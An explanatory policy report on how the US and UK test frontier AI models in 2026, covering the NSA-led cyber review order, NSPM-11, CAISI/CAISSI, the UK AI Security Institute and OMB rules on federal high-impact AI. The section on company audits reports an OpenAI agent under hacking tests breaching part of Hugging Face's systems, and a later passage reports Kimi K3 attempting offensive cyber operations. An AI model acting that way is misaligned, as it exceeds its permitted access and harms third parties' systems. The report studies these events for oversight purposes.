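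Pressure on companies is more likely to come from outside the order. Ropes & Gray expects that companies could come to feel obliged to accept the voluntary terms. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* lists the means of pressure the government already has, including contracts, research funding and export controls. Within weeks of the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to one frontier model, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was calling the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

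Nguyen's technical concern is that a model that looks unremarkable in isolated tests may become a potent hacking tool once someone connects it to other software and real networks. Nguyen would therefore have the designation cover the whole system, including its data and how it is deployed. Too narrow a definition would leave dangerous abilities untested, while too broad a definition would overload the few people able to do the testing. The shortage of specialists is one of the better arguments for a single-domain programme, since adding discrimination and employment would stretch them further.

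To address the lack of outside checks, the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) suggests that federally funded research centres assess the standards behind the tests. It also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA, because the order contains no such criteria. Both changes would leave the security agencies in charge.

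### Fixing the flaws: Treasury's clearinghouse

Testing can show that a model is able to break into a water company's computers, but someone still has to fix the flaws it exploits. The order therefore also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities within 30 days, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for flaws so that participants do not duplicate work. It is also to confirm that the flaws are real, decide which to fix first, and help distribute the patches.

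Although the Treasury seems an odd choice because CISA already does similar work, it is responsible for the security of the financial sector, and its secretary, Scott Bessent, called in the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos. Matthew Ferren, the other contributor to the Council on Foreign Relations' assessment, offers a less flattering explanation, that the Treasury may be one of the few places with enough capacity left. According to Horizon, CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. CISA's condition weakens the argument that security agencies other than the NSA already have the people for the job.

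Ferren describes the whole order as an attempt to give defenders a head start, but doubts that the head start will last. Finding flaws is often easier than fixing them, and school districts and water plants may leave known flaws open because they lack the time or money to install patches. Other developers may also soon match a tested model's abilities, and researchers have already reproduced Mythos-style discovery of flaws with models that anyone can download. Ferren still calls the order an important first step.

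### The companion memorandum, NSPM-11

The order covers models that companies plan to release, while the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) deals mainly with AI that the government buys or builds for defence and intelligence. Nguyen, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, sees the memorandum's purpose as managing the government's dependence on AI infrastructure it does not own.

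NSPM-11 considerably expands the NSA's role. The agency's AI Security Center is to help form partnerships with willing companies to protect their technology. These may involve sharing intelligence on threats, running joint attack exercises, vetting staff and securing data centres. The partnerships are meant to address dangers such as malicious distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. The NSA also helps write a joint strategy for managing AI risks and, with the defence secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security systems. These methods could also shape how officials judge commercial models, although the memorandum does not require that.

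The Energy Department, which would run everything under S. 2938, has no task in the June order. In NSPM-11 it has several, mostly shared with the defence and intelligence agencies:

- helping to plan secure computing facilities and an AI test range for national security, if Congress provides the money
- applying AI to national security through the Genesis Mission, the department's programme for using AI in science
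- joining the partnerships that protect companies' technology
- setting up exchanges through which security agencies can share data and models

None of this means the department tests commercial models. Horizon thinks the department's laboratories could plausibly take on some of that work if NIST's centre shrinks.

The memorandum also requires security agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that the armed forces depend on. This requirement followed a dispute in which the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to waive its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The dispute may make developers hesitate to give an unreleased model to an agency of the same department.

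### The August framework and open models

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline but decided not to publish it, and that the threshold for covered models is also secret. Most public information about the framework comes from people briefed on staff-level meetings with companies on 4 August.

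According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered frontier model is a closed-source model that has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several agencies would review each model, which the government would keep in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. The White House encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, since an early version might behave differently from the one the public gets. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had jointly asked for freedom to keep comparing versions of their models during development, and the White House agreed, according to a Politico report cited by Campus Technology.

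This reported definition differs from the order's, which covers any model that reaches a threshold of cyber ability. The framework excludes every open-weight model, whatever its cyber ability. "National security risks" could also extend beyond cyber. On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration how it would classify models, which agencies would decide and how a developer could appeal.

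Defenders of the exclusion point out that the programme depends on cooperation. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says the programme "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. Their developers have no reason to seek the US government's approval. The government could address these models separately, for example by restricting American companies' dealings with the developers or advising against using the models. NIST already evaluates some of them after release.

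The administration also wants American open models to succeed. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said on the day of the briefings that he wanted them to become the world's preferred choice. Open models cost less and let an organisation keep sensitive data on its own computers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, suspects that the administration fears a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

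However, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, warned that the exclusion could help Chinese open-source companies. Campus Technology points out that downloadable weights do not make a model less dangerous and may make it harder to control.

Hoefer is convincing about Chinese developers but does not explain why an American company planning an open release should be unable to volunteer for the same review. Testing before release is arguably more valuable for open models, because a developer can add safeguards to a closed model later but can't recall weights that people have downloaded. The framework reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, and a voluntary test beforehand would not conflict with that. Officials seem to have noticed the gap. Mitchell reported that they told companies at the August briefing that they were considering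 adding open-weight models.

### Company audits and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary accord that leaves much of the checking to the companies. Each company agrees to set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and have a board committee review the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The controls are supposed to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to stop them from hacking other systems.

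These audits measure something different from the NSA's benchmark. An auditor might confirm that a company records everything its agents do without finding out how easily those agents could break into a bank. The reported terms do not require companies to send the results to the government, and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says it may later make sense to turn the steps into law.

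Recent events give reason to doubt that internal controls are enough. In July, an OpenAI agent being tested for hacking ability breached part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Duball, the *New York Times* later reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months earlier. An outside auditor and a board committee might have given those employees another way to raise their concerns, but only if the auditor looked for such complaints and the board acted on them.

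Trump had also promised to name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The force is meant to coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests, and to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

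The Force coordinates policy, and the announcement, as reported, does not direct it to test models. But it covers much more than the June order. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes Clayton as taking over broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. Commerce had fought in May to keep evaluation away from the intelligence director's office, and five months later the director was leading the government's work on AI as a whole.

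Control over testing also moved towards the White House that autumn. The administration planned to have three senior officials from NIST's testing centre report to Cairncross and the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By 8 November, staff at the centre were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The NSA and the centre continued to work together, and in October they joined CISA in issuing advice on handling AI-related incidents, according to an NSA press release (2026). The NSA's director remained responsible for designating covered models after these changes.

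### What the order leaves out

A programme that tests only for hacking can miss other national security dangers. A model might be mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a pathogen, and a cyber benchmark would not detect that. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, calls the focus on cyber understandable. Horizon observes that the choice of lead agencies reflects where models had their first large effect, and that a similar shock in biology would probably bring in other agencies.

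The order gives no one the task of assessing a model's effects on civil liberties or employment. If Northlight's model could exploit hospital software, marked down job applicants from one ethnic group and did most of a claims clerk's work, the benchmark would measure only the first. A tester who noticed the other two would have no duty to report them and no obvious person to tell.

NSPM-11 addresses civil liberties only in the government's own use of AI. It bars security agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance. It holds commanders and agency heads responsible for obeying but names no independent body to check whether they do, so an innocent person wrongly flagged by an intelligence agency's software would depend on that agency to find its own mistake. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing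 Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, dismisses these protections as "lip service".

The administration keeps the scope narrow mainly because it regards wider oversight as a burden on innovation. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order contrasts Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with Trump's partnership with industry, and presents cyber and national security as the areas where new capabilities require government and companies to act together. Cairncross argued in August that a regulatory regime would strangle growth and be obsolete within 48 hours. His argument applies much less to measurement than to fixed rules, since officials could study what AI does to hiring or wages without telling any developer what to build.

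Urgency and scarce staff are better reasons. Someone can use a newly released model to attack a hospital the same day, whereas its effects on wages may take years to appear. Few people can test either kind of effect well, so it made sense to start with attacks. The administration can also point to its March 2026 proposals to Congress, which cover subjects including free speech and an "AI-ready workforce", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11. Training programmes may help workers whatever happens, but the government will not learn from them which jobs AI is eliminating.

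## A civilian testing centre that works with other agencies: CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute

CAISI, NIST's civilian testing centre, had completed more than 40 evaluations and had agreements with five leading American developers by the time Trump signed the June order. The UK AI Security Institute does similar work. Neither body can order a company to submit a model or delay a release, so both depend on developers' voluntary cooperation and on help from other parts of government.

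### The case for a civilian host

Testers learn most about a model's dangerous abilities when its developer removes the safeguards first. If a tester used such a version to find a security flaw in software that foreign power stations rely on, an NSA analyst might want to keep the flaw secret so that the agency could exploit it. NIST does no spying, so its testers would not have that motive. The developer's foreign customers would also have less reason to fear that the company was working for American intelligence if NIST did the testing.

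NIST's reputation helps too. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, April 2026) describes the agency as having been a "trusted and impartial leader" in technical standards for over a century and cites its measurement expertise. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, told the White House that the centre had become a trusted resource for the leading developers. Budd also praised the NSA's cyber expertise and asked that the centre and the NSA be allowed to work together.

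Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, also points out that no single agency has all the expertise needed to review models. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking but is the wrong agency to assess whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Uren concludes that intelligence agencies should take part in assessments but not be in charge of them, because AI's implications are too wide-ranging. A civilian centre could call on the NSA to help test for hacking risks and on government biologists to help test for biological ones.

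OpenAI, a company that the centre tests, made the fullest version of the case in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), released on the day Trump signed the order. It proposes making CAISI the government's main institution for frontier AI safety. The paper's premise is that elected governments should decide how fast AI develops and need independent technical advice to do so. Congress would first establish the centre in law, with a director who reports to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet-level official. Security and scientific agencies would lend it staff and data, and it would gain access to classified computers.

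Once the centre had enough staff and equipment, developers would have to let it evaluate the most capable models before releasing them to the public. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not block a release. Developers would publish the findings and explain how they had responded. If the centre missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Some of these terms suit OpenAI. A missed deadline would deprive the public of a test without hurting the company, and the plan would override state laws on the same risks. But OpenAI also asked for compulsory evaluation and published findings, neither of which is in the June order, so its support for CAISI is hard to dismiss as a request for a weaker examiner.

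OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the order "gets the balance right", according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). But another executive, Chris Lehane, said the company would press Trump to hand evaluation to CAISI, which had the "sophisticated testing" required and already had close relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic. Lehane also wanted criteria for the threshold at which the order would cover a model.

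The best objection to OpenAI's position, which defenders of the NSA already make, is that civilian testers without secret knowledge cannot tell a new threat from an old one. OpenAI would have the security agencies share what they know. Sharing would work well for computers and most data, but an intelligence agency may refuse to tell outsiders which hacking techniques it has seen or used. Secrecy also creates problems for testing by the NSA. CNN's Gold reports in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that some people in the dispute thought the agency's rules for sensitive information would complicate testing. A reasonable compromise would be for CAISI to run the programme and the NSA to conduct the few tests that depend on its secrets.

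One can support a civilian host without supporting a broad programme. OpenAI, for example, would have CAISI study cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and AI that speeds up its own development, but does not assign it any work on discrimination or employment.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration gave the US AI Safety Institute a wider remit in November 2023. The institute was to develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide places where researchers could study emerging risks and known harms. NIST also set up a consortium of companies, universities and non-profits to work with the institute. Under the consortium's agreement, members were asked to help find and fix discriminatory behaviour in models.

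The Trump administration began to narrow this work before it changed the name. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent consortium members a new agreement that left out AI safety, responsible AI and fairness. NIST instead asked members to help reduce "ideological bias".

Officials then considered calling the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. A draft announcement kept most of its responsibilities, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). In June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, chose a name without the word "safety". He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI would be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial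 AI systems. Its six duties changed the subjects the institute covered as follows.

| Subject | AI Safety Institute | CAISI from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Included | Kept, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" |
| Voluntary agreements with developers | Included | Kept |
| Guidelines and voluntary standards | Included | Kept, with an emphasis on security |
| Discriminatory behaviour in models | Part of the consortium's research | Dropped |
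| Authenticating AI-generated content | Included | Dropped from the centre's duties |
| Comparing American and foreign AI, and tracking the adoption of foreign systems | Not a stated duty | Added |
| Backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | Not a stated duty | Added |
| Resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology | Not a stated duty | Added |

The last addition makes the centre an advocate for the industry it tests. A foreign regulator who reads a favourable CAISI report on an American model may reasonably wonder whether export interests influenced it. The centre could reduce that suspicion by publishing its methods and testing American and Chinese models in the same way.

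None of the six duties concerns employment. Free expression returned in a narrow form a month later, when the administration used its AI Action Plan to direct CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers. The instruction doesn't cover American models that refuse to discuss lawful subjects. In August 2026, Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, complained in a letter to Lutnick that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on Chinese propaganda and censorship, and asked whether the centre would test for them in future (Khanna (2026)).

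The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, but almost nothing else changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six duties, with "SI" in place of "AI". It also refers to "NIST staff" where Lutnick's statement named the Information Technology Laboratory, another part of NIST that works on AI.

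### How the centre shares its work

The centre gets much of its specialist help through a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which the AI Safety Institute set up in November 2024 and which CAISI now chairs. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members came from these departments and agencies:

- Commerce, through the institute itself
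- Defense, including the NSA and the department's digital and AI office
- Energy, with ten of its national laboratories
- Homeland Security, including CISA
- Health and Human Services, through the National Institutes of Health

By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. Members develop tests together, carry out joint risk assessments and run red-team exercises. This work covers nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber threats, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, among other subjects. The NSA worked with the civilian centre for well over a year before officials fought over which of the two should lead.

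CAISI gets models to test through voluntary agreements with developers. It renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, and on 5 May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements allow testing before and after release, including on classified computers. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. A NIST presentation (2026) adds that developers waive their terms of service so that testers can try to break a model's protections, and that the centre shares its results with the developers in confidence.

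Northlight might send CAISI an unreleased model without safeguards. The centre's staff would run automated tests of coding, reasoning and mathematics, then ask specialists from the TRAINS agencies to examine the model's cyber, chemical and biological abilities. If a specialist found the flaw in hospital software, CAISI would tell Northlight, which could strengthen its safeguards or release the model unchanged. The specialists could also warn their own agencies. As under the June order, nobody would test the model for bias against job applicants or examine its effect on claims clerks.

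CAISI also works with companies that do not build frontier models. Its research agreements with outside evaluators such as METR and SecureBio give it access to private benchmarks. Some agreements also let it use companies' proprietary data to track how AI is spreading through the economy, and economists could use such data to study employment.

In March 2026, CAISI also signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies and runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try out and buy AI systems. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the centre will help design tests of performance, security and functionality in the tasks that officials actually do. It will also help write guidance for checking systems before use and develop tools for measuring how they perform afterwards.

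This could matter for civil liberties, because a benefits office might choose software partly based on these tests. But equal treatment is not among the qualities NIST lists. The office could learn that a fraud detector is accurate overall but would still have to check for itself whether the errors fall mainly on one ethnic group. Adding that comparison would take little extra work where the office already has the data, since the testers will be measuring accuracy anyway.

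### The other half of NIST

NIST studies some of the wider effects of AI, mostly in its Information Technology Laboratory. The laboratory works on how to measure whether AI systems are trustworthy, while CAISI concentrates on security, foreign competition and the spread of American AI. One of the laboratory's programmes, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, helps organisations evaluate the good and bad effects of systems they use. Another tests models that generate text, images, video and code, and a third helps forensic examiners detect deepfakes.

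The division makes sense because a chemist testing for weapons knowledge needs different skills from a researcher studying how people use a chatbot. It also lets NIST continue its work on trustworthiness while political attention is on security. The drawback is that CAISI holds the agreements with frontier developers. The presentation describes privileged access to models as a benefit of CAISI's partnerships and mentions no equivalent for the laboratory.

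The laboratory's wider work is just as exposed to political change. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that companies use to identify and reduce harms, treats privacy and the control of harmful bias as part of trustworthiness. The AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Ten industry groups, including the American Bankers Association, asked Lutnick to keep the framework's core structure and functions. BSA's *Industry groups preserve AI risk frameworks core purposes* quotes them as calling it a "widely recognized approach to AI governance". Businesses had built their own procedures on the framework, so they had a reason to defend it that had little to do with civil liberties.

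The Action Plan asked NIST to help measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks in fields such as healthcare and energy. NIST has begun with manufacturing and cybersecurity. Such a study might show that nurses finish their paperwork in half the time, but not whether the hospital then treats more patients or employs fewer nurses. The researchers could also track staffing and pay at the same sites for a year or two, which would provide useful evidence about the labour market.

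### The contest with the national security agencies

CAISI's troubles in 2026 began before the June order. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. According to Reuters' summary of a report in The Information, a senior Commerce official said Lutnick invited the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to manage the centre jointly that same month. Commerce was sharing control of the centre with the White House while its officials were resisting a larger role for the intelligence agencies.

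The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI became part of the same quarrel. Within days of the announcement, CAISI deleted it from its website. Gold's sources said the White House had requested this because the notice would conflict with an order Trump was planning. The White House then told CAISI to stop communicating with the public, which paused its reports on models, and kept it out of meetings with other agencies. Exclusion from those meetings was arguably more damaging than the loss of the web page, because CAISI's purpose includes coordinating tests across government.

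The centre continued testing models, but this had little effect on decisions. When the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, CAISI seems to have tested the model concerned only days earlier, and its new director, Chris Fall, had reportedly been briefed on the model's abilities. Yet Transformer found that the decision resulted mainly from a struggle for influence among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. If officials have no duty to read CAISI's test results, the results do little to inform decisions like this one.

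Fall resigned in July after three months in the job, the Commerce Department confirmed to Axios (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head and still held both jobs in November.

The NSA did not clearly win the contest. Horizon noted that the Commerce Department became more central again in the weeks after the order. By October, the civilian centre had a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release. A White House official cited coordination problems with Commerce to justify having the centre's leaders report to the White House.

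People disagree about whether that helps. Some people interviewed for an Associated Press report carried by ABC News thought closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Critics feared that officials might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Both could be right. CAISI had too little influence when it was further from the president, but its value to everyone else depends on results that don't change with his priorities.

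### The narrowing of the UK institute

Britain's institute also began with a wider remit. The government originally planned for it to test for social harms, such as biased outputs, as well as dangerous capabilities. In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute, and the government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

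Kyle's reason was that the institute should protect people from those who would use AI against them. The government listed the dangers as the use of AI to help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It also created a team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on studying criminal misuse. Ministers linked the change to their plans for economic growth as well, arguing that people would adopt AI more readily if they trusted the state to handle its gravest dangers. Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change, but this is hard to reconcile with the announcement, which ruled out some subjects.

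Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly removed bias from the institute's remit. A defender of the change could fairly argue that Britain already has equality and data protection regulators, and that a small group of specialists in weapons and hacking would add little to their work on hiring software. The argument is weaker for frontier models, because neither regulator has the AI Security Institute's access to them before release. If thousands of companies build products on a model that treats ethnic groups differently, a regulator has to find the same fault in one product after another.

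The institute has kept some work on wider social effects. It led the research for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 language models. The researchers found that the methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make its statements less accurate. The institute has also surveyed people about their use of chatbots for emotional support. Mass persuasion can count as a threat to national security, and the public can also learn something about free debate from research on it. Discrimination in hiring is harder to describe as a security problem, so it is more likely to fall outside the institute's remit.

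UK AISI's security work has made it influential. Transformer reports that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Part of the difference is that UK AISI has much more money and staff than CAISI. It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulators' work. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. A civilian institute can evidently have close ties to intelligence agencies and still lead testing.

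The British and American centres first tested a model together in 2024 and still work together, though both have since been renamed and the American president has changed. In July 2026, they jointly tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Khanna's letter quotes their conclusion that its safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development or offensive cyber operations".

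### Agreements that ministers can change

That record suggests the design is more durable than it looks. TRAINS grew under an administration that had rescinded the order behind its parent institute, and developers kept supplying models while CAISI lost two directors in four months. Voluntary agreements can also be changed quickly. NIST says it drafted the latest ones to leave room for responding to rapid advances in AI, and adding a new kind of test does not require Congress to act.

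The same flexibility lets a minister change what the testers look for. Lutnick in the United States and Kyle in Britain could each drop subjects from their centre's remit, including bias in frontier models, by issuing a statement, without a vote in the legislature. Developers can also withdraw from voluntary agreements, and CAISI has no legal means of regaining access if a major company does so.

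More than 45 organisations, including some American technology companies, asked Congress to make the AI Safety Institute permanent, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech leaders AI innovators underscore importance of AI Safety Institute*. They supported a bill by Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, whose cosponsors included Marsha Blackburn. They warned that without the institute, the United States risked ceding leadership on AI testing and standards to other countries. Congress did not pass the bill, so Lutnick was free to replace the institute a year after the campaign.

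A newer bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would put CAISI's present work into law. The House Science Committee considered it in late June 2026. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the bill would let the centre do something similar to its current work, "but maybe a little bit better". A permanent legal basis might also attract staff who would hesitate to join a centre that the next commerce secretary could abolish. The bill would not require developers to take part or officials to follow the centre's advice.

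The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should move from NIST to another part of the Commerce Department or become a separate agency within the department. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy Department, the State Department or the Pentagon. They worry that Commerce's purpose of promoting economic growth can conflict with reporting that a profitable product is dangerous. Moving CAISI to the Pentagon would create a different conflict, since the armed forces want to use the same models.

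A separate draft bill, the Great American AI Act by Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would take CAISI out of NIST and have it license private bodies to audit frontier models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's recommendations. The licensing role would give CAISI a power that companies could not negotiate away.

Legislation would make the centre harder to abolish, but the duties it assigned would matter just as much. If Congress copied CAISI's current list into law, it would protect the testing of cyber and biological risks but also make the omission of discrimination harder to reverse. A short clause requiring the centre to share access and relevant findings with civil rights and labour agencies would let those agencies learn about a model before it affected the people they are supposed to protect, while leaving the centre's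 specialists free to concentrate on security.

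## Assessment by the agencies already responsible for civil liberties and work

CAISI's supporters can justify leaving discrimination and employment out of its work only if someone else assesses them. Every federal agency already has to check the AI it uses in decisions about the public, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the law against discrimination at work. The Labor Department and the statistical agencies track jobs and wages. Under this design, they all keep those duties instead of passing them to a central evaluator.

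### Law, data and the power to stop a system

If a hiring program rejects more applicants from one ethnic group, whether it breaks the law depends partly on what the job requires and whether the employer could have chosen good staff by a fairer method. EEOC lawyers routinely deal with such questions. In April 2023, the heads of the EEOC, two consumer protection agencies and the Justice Department's civil rights division said in a joint statement that existing law applies to automated systems as it does to other practices.

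The agencies also hold the evidence needed for these assessments. A benefits office has years of claims and knows which refusals were overturned on appeal, so it can compare a program's answers with the right ones. The statistical agencies collect confidential returns from employers and households, which a testing centre could see only under new legal agreements. Monroe (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, maps the federal data relevant to AI in the workplace.

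A benefits office that finds a serious fault can switch the program off the same day, whereas CAISI can only advise. The office's duty to look for faults does not depend on the size of the model. Under the federal rules on agencies' own AI, no system is too simple to be covered, so the rules apply to small programs that S. 2938's compute threshold would exclude.

Some supporters combine this design with security testing elsewhere. The Foundation for American Innovation, which wants only vetted security teams to have access to unreleased models, looks to the Labor Department for evidence on jobs. Its *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* (2025) notes that some economists expect modest effects on employment in the near term, while other economists and several leading developers warn of large effects within one to five years. Without better evidence, officials could be unprepared for job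 losses, or a shortage of skilled people could slow the adoption of AI.

### M-25-21 and high-impact AI

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for most of the government's own AI. Its *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) replaced a Biden memorandum on 3 April 2025. It tells agencies to adopt AI faster while protecting civil rights, civil liberties and privacy. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, M-25-21 kept much of the Biden structure, including a chief AI officer in each agency and public inventories of how agencies use AI.

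The strictest rules apply to high-impact AI. A system falls into this category when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on:

- someone's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment or other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
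- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including classified information

The memorandum also lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact, including identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk posed by immigrants, deciding who qualifies for benefits, detecting benefit fraud, and hiring or dismissing federal staff. An official can rebut the presumption for a particular system by sending the chief AI officer a written explanation, and the agency must publish a summary. Having a person approve each decision does not by itself take a system out of the category.

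Much therefore depends on what "principal basis" means. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that in August the federal personnel office told agencies that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category. Suppose 900 people apply for a post, a program ranks them, and a manager reads the top 50 applications and chooses the winner. The ranking was the only basis for rejecting the other 850 applicants. If an agency treated the program as mere support because a manager made the final choice, it would be avoiding the rules in the cases where they matter most.

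Before using a high-impact system, an agency must run tests that reflect the results it expects in practice. If the vendor won't share the model, the agency can send it queries and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and ask for the results. The agency must also write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, the quality of its data, its costs and its possible effects on the public's privacy and rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.

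Once the system is running, the agency has to monitor it, train its operators and maintain suitable human oversight. It must also give people affected by the system's decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". However, M-25-21 does not require the agency to tell people that AI was involved, so a claimant may not know to ask whether the software made a mistake.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following these practices, and they must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. The rule is binding, but each agency is mostly responsible for enforcing its own compliance. The Federation of American Scientists has also found that agencies and vendors struggle to tell at what stage of a purchase they should assess risks. An agency that assesses them only after signing the contract will find it expensive to act on a bad result.

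### Waivers

Within an agency, only the chief AI officer can waive any of the minimum practices for a particular system. The officer must find, in writing, that following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid, and the agency must publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the officer approves them.

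M-25-21 requires chief AI officers both to promote AI and to police it. An officer whose superiors judge the agency by how quickly it adopts AI has a reason to find that a safeguard gets in the way and to waive it. Publishing the justification lets advocacy groups challenge a weak one, but only after the officer has granted the waiver.

FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reports that a Department of Homeland Security directive in force since September lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including the ban on improper large-scale surveillance. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that the officer can waive a requirement indefinitely, without review by the privacy or civil rights offices and without notifying Congress or the public.

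The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the officer cannot use one to avoid M-25-21's reporting rules. This requirement gives the surveillance ban little protection, because M-25-21 requires agencies to manage the risks of high-impact AI but bans no particular use. The department can therefore drop its own ban unless another law prevents it. This matters in practice because Immigration and Customs Enforcement, part of the department, awarded a $125 million contract in September for services that would let it monitor a million people.

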